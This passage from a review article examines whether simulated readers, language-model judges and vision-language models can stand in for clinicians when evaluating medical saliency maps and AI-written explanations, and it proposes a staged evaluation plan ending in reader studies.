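Both trials favoured tomosynthesis overall, so a regulator would probably have reached the same decision from either one. But their results differed for microcalcifications. The human result is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −0.11 to +0.02, but the simulated result of +0.027 still falls outside it. Badano and colleagues suggest this is because virtual patients don't move, so small deposits look sharper than they would in a real image. The human trial also defined calcified lesions more broadly.

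Another possible reason is that the simulated readers were given the exact location of any possible lesion. In *Convolutional Neural Network Model Observers Discount Signal-like Anatomical Structures During Search*, Jonnalagadda, Barufaldi and colleagues (2024) had 12 radiologists search virtual breast images while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The channelized Hotelling observer did about as well as a neural network when both were given the location, but much worse when they had to search. It often mistook normal anatomy for a lesion in places where the radiologists hadn't looked. The network's false alarms were more humanlike, falling in places where the radiologists looked longer and more often.

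Even the network failed to predict how hard people find it to spot small targets in a stack of slices, according to VIU Lab's *New paper by Aditya shows why CNN model observers can be better* (2025). People see little detail away from where they are looking, a limit the network doesn't have. Microcalcifications in tomosynthesis are such targets, so this may partly explain why VICTRE's results for them were too optimistic.

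VICTRE is still fairly good evidence that simulated readers can rank two imaging techniques. The researchers adjusted the lesions until mammography performed as well as in published studies, so its simulated accuracy is not an independent result. But they didn't analyse the tomosynthesis results while developing the models, so they couldn't have tuned the difference between the two techniques. They estimate that VICTRE used a third of the resources of the human trial. They want such simulations to complement human trials and make them smaller, not to replace them. Researchers still use model observers in this way. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026), for example, uses one based on deep learning to find when faster MRI scans start to lose diagnostic detail.

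VICTRE's success with simulated readers doesn't extend to saliency maps. Its readers had no classifier to consult, so they could not over-rely on one. A simulated clinician using a saliency map would have to reproduce both what a radiologist can see in an image and how much they trust the classifier.

### A simulated learner that chooses explanations

Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, used a simulated learner to select explanations for doctors instead of grading them. They applied Bayesian teaching, which some of the same researchers had tried on everyday photographs, to a classifier that detects pneumothorax. If $\Theta$ is the classifier's answer for an X-ray and $D$ is a set of example X-rays, the probability of choosing $D$ as the explanation is

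$$P_T(D \mid \Theta) \propto P_L(\Theta \mid D)\,P_T(D)$$

Here $P_L(\Theta \mid D)$ is the probability that the learner reaches the classifier's answer after studying $D$. The term $P_T(D)$ limits the choice to sets with one correct detection, one correct negative, one false alarm and one missed case. For each X-ray, the program tried 10,000 sets and picked one that made the learner almost certain of the classifier's answer.

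The learner was a copy of the classifier that had to relearn the final decision rule from the four examples. It therefore processed X-rays just as the classifier did. Radiologists process them differently, so examples that teach the learner well may not teach a radiologist anything.

Seven radiology residents and a medical student each predicted the classifier's answers for eight X-rays after seeing the examples. Every image came with a saliency map. The classifier was wrong on four of the eight X-rays, so belief projection with perfect diagnoses would have scored four. Participants averaged six. But the test had no condition without explanations, and the map showed the pixel-by-pixel probabilities from which the classifier calculates its answer. Participants could have predicted many of the answers just by checking the map for a bright patch.

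The participants then saw the classifier's answers for 16 more X-rays each and decided whether they would certify it for similar images. They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right and 25 of the 64 where it was wrong. They mostly certified it when they agreed with its answer, which they could have done without any explanation, so this difference is weak evidence that the explanations helped them decide when to trust it.

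Participants saw the four examples and the map for half of these X-rays, and only the map for the other half. The examples made no reliable difference. Only this comparison tests what the simulated learner contributed, but with eight participants it could easily have missed a benefit. A larger study could compare the learner's choices with randomly chosen examples.

### Language models that judge medical text

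xHAIM, a system that Petridis, Margaritis and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic AI in Medicine; improved performance and explainability*, introduced, predicts diagnoses and outcomes for intensive care patients. A language model explains each prediction in writing and cites the patient's records. To grade these explanations, a second language model first writes a critique of each one, then scores it from 1 to 5 on three qualities. Two people scored 50 explanations for each of two tasks, and the researchers compared the average scores:

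| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fluid around the lung** | | | |
| Citations | 4.26 | 4.00 | 4.18 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.26 | 3.96 | 4.20 |
| Overall quality | 3.84 | 3.80 | 3.90 |
| **Death within 48 hours** | | | |
| Citations | 3.74 | 3.68 | 3.42 |
| Factual accuracy | 3.64 | 3.70 | 3.36 |
| Overall quality | 4.00 | 3.80 | 4.04 |

The researchers took this as strong alignment with human judgement and used the language model to score 1,000 explanations. But similar averages don't show that the model can tell good explanations from bad ones. If people gave half the explanations a 5 and the other half a 3, a model that swapped the two scores would have the same average. Both annotators were co-authors who worked at an operations research centre, not a hospital.

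High scores wouldn't show that the explanations were faithful. The model that writes them receives a summary of the patient's records and the prediction, but no information about how the predictor weighed the evidence. One explanation of a low predicted risk of death includes a guess about what the predictor "likely weighed" most heavily.

*MRI2Rep* (2026) made a better comparison, though for written reports of liver scans. Two radiologists read 100 reports without knowing which 40 came from an AI system. They accepted 75% and 70% of the AI reports, while the automated judge, Claude 3.5, accepted 61.8%. The paper calls the judge's strictness desirable. That may be true for screening if the judge rejects the same reports that radiologists would, but acceptance rates alone can't show whether it does.

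*AgentsEval* (2026) has several language-model agents imitate the stages of a radiologist's reasoning to evaluate reports, but leaves validation with people to future work.

### How reliable VLMs are with medical images

A VLM that grades medical saliency maps also has to interpret the image under the map. In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026) asked 16 open VLMs to rate the quality of medical images from 1 to 5, then damaged the images or added an irrelevant sentence to the prompt.

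Some of the changes in the models' scores were sensible. Pixelation, which destroys fine detail, lowered scores by 21% on average, and changes in brightness lowered them by less than 1%. But one model's scores rose by 31% when the researchers added noise to mammograms with calcifications, perhaps because it misidentified specks of noise as calcifications.

The added sentences had surprisingly large effects. Telling the models that an undamaged image came from a world-class institution raised the average score by 17%, and telling them that it came from an old device lowered it by 15%. On one set of mammograms, the scores of the model InternVL-8B nearly doubled when averaged over all the added sentences, both flattering and unflattering. The presence of an extra sentence may therefore have mattered more than its content.

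The study had no human ratings, so it can't show which model's scores were closest to a radiologist's. It also left out the leading commercial models, which may be less sensitive to irrelevant details. Still, the results suggest that a prompt for grading saliency maps shouldn't mention the hospital or the equipment, and that researchers should test whether an irrelevant sentence changes the grades. They also suggest getting a second set of scores from a different family of models, since models from the same family gave similar scores, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.83.

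A medical VLM may also barely use the image. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) found that LLaVA-RAD, a VLM for chest X-rays, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. The paper also tested whether other VLMs used the image and whether their own heatmaps highlighted the regions that affected their answers. None of the VLMs met both criteria, including a version of CheXagent, the model that *WeNLEX* uses in place of a human reviewer. Two ordinary X-ray classifiers met both, so the test was not impossibly hard.

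Repeating a question won't reveal these problems. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) tested four commercial chat models on eye charts. The models gave the same answer when asked again 96–100% of the time, but their accuracy ranged from 43% to 97%.

Models do worse on harder medical questions. In *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Understand OCT?* (2026), the best model tested, GPT-5.4-mini, got nearly 38% of multiple-choice questions about retinal scans wrong. It is a small model, and current leading models would probably do better.

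No published study seems to have validated a simulated reviewer of medical saliency maps against clinicians' decisions using those maps. The closest evidence is on how clinicians rate the maps. In *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), two radiologists rated chest X-ray heatmaps from 1 to 5. Their ratings had correlations of 0.46 and 0.43 with the heatmaps' overlap with the correct region, and 0.60 and 0.54 with a measure of how clearly that region stood out. Both measures are simple formulas, so a VLM would have to outperform them to be worth using where marked regions are available.

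Researchers could start to fill the gap with existing reader studies. They could give simulated doctors the same images, predictions and maps that participants saw in Kayser and colleagues' experiment, and check whether each type of explanation changes the simulated decisions as it changed the real ones. They would have to compare the results separately for right and wrong predictions, and check that the VLM had not learned the study's results during training.

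### Dividing the work

Until someone runs such a test, a hospital or developer can use simulation to narrow the choice of methods, but not to show that a map is safe for clinicians to use.

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Do the maps depend on what the classifier learned and used? | Tests on the classifier, such as randomizing its weights or swapping side markers |
| Do the maps contain the information that the task requires? | Trained agents, with and without maps |
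| Do the maps highlight the abnormality? | Overlap with regions that experts have already marked |
| Is the highlighted structure clinically relevant, and do maps look worse when the classifier is wrong? | Ratings by several experts |
| Do the maps change diagnoses, reading times or over-reliance? | A reader study |

The tests in the first three rows are easy to repeat, and they should use local images. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports that, for the same classifier, Grad-CAM's hit rate in the pointing game was 54% on X-rays from Stanford but 33% on X-rays from two hospitals in Vietnam. The mix of abnormalities may explain some of the difference, but a hospital in Hanoi would still be wrong to rely on the Stanford figure. A developer should also repeat the tests after every update to the classifier.

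A VLM can help sort large numbers of maps at this stage, for example by flagging maps that highlight the edge of the film so that a person can look at them first. If it has passed the checks for simulated reviewers on similar images, its grades can also help decide which methods experts see. The experts should still rate one or two of the methods it rejected, because otherwise nobody would notice if it was discarding good ones.

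Ratings from one expert aren't enough to test a simulated radiologist. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, agreement between individual radiologists on six chest X-ray findings ranged from 0.18 for nodules to 0.51 for fractures and enlarged hearts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A simulated radiologist that closely matched one of them might therefore match another poorly.

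Experts' preferences can't replace a reader study. In *Lack of agreement between radiologists*, six radiologists judged how likely breast lesions were to be malignant, using four versions of each CT image. They later ranked the versions by preference, and they had not performed best with the version they liked best. The same could easily happen with saliency maps.

How much of this work is needed depends on who will see the maps. A developer who uses them to look for shortcuts can often stop before the reader study, because they can alter the image to check whether the classifier relies on, say, a side marker. A hospital that plans to show maps to its doctors needs evidence from a reader study with the same kind of classifier, display and clinicians. Without that evidence, it could show only the prediction, if a reader study supports that.

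Screening can save doctors a lot of time. If a hospital is considering 12 saliency methods, and 10 doctors each read 60 images per study arm at one minute per image, each arm takes 10 hours of doctors' time. Testing all 12 methods, along with an arm without AI and an arm with only the prediction, would take 140 hours. If screening reduces the 12 methods to four and expert ratings reduce those to one, the study takes 30 hours. The ratings add four hours if three experts spend 20 seconds on each of 60 maps per method.
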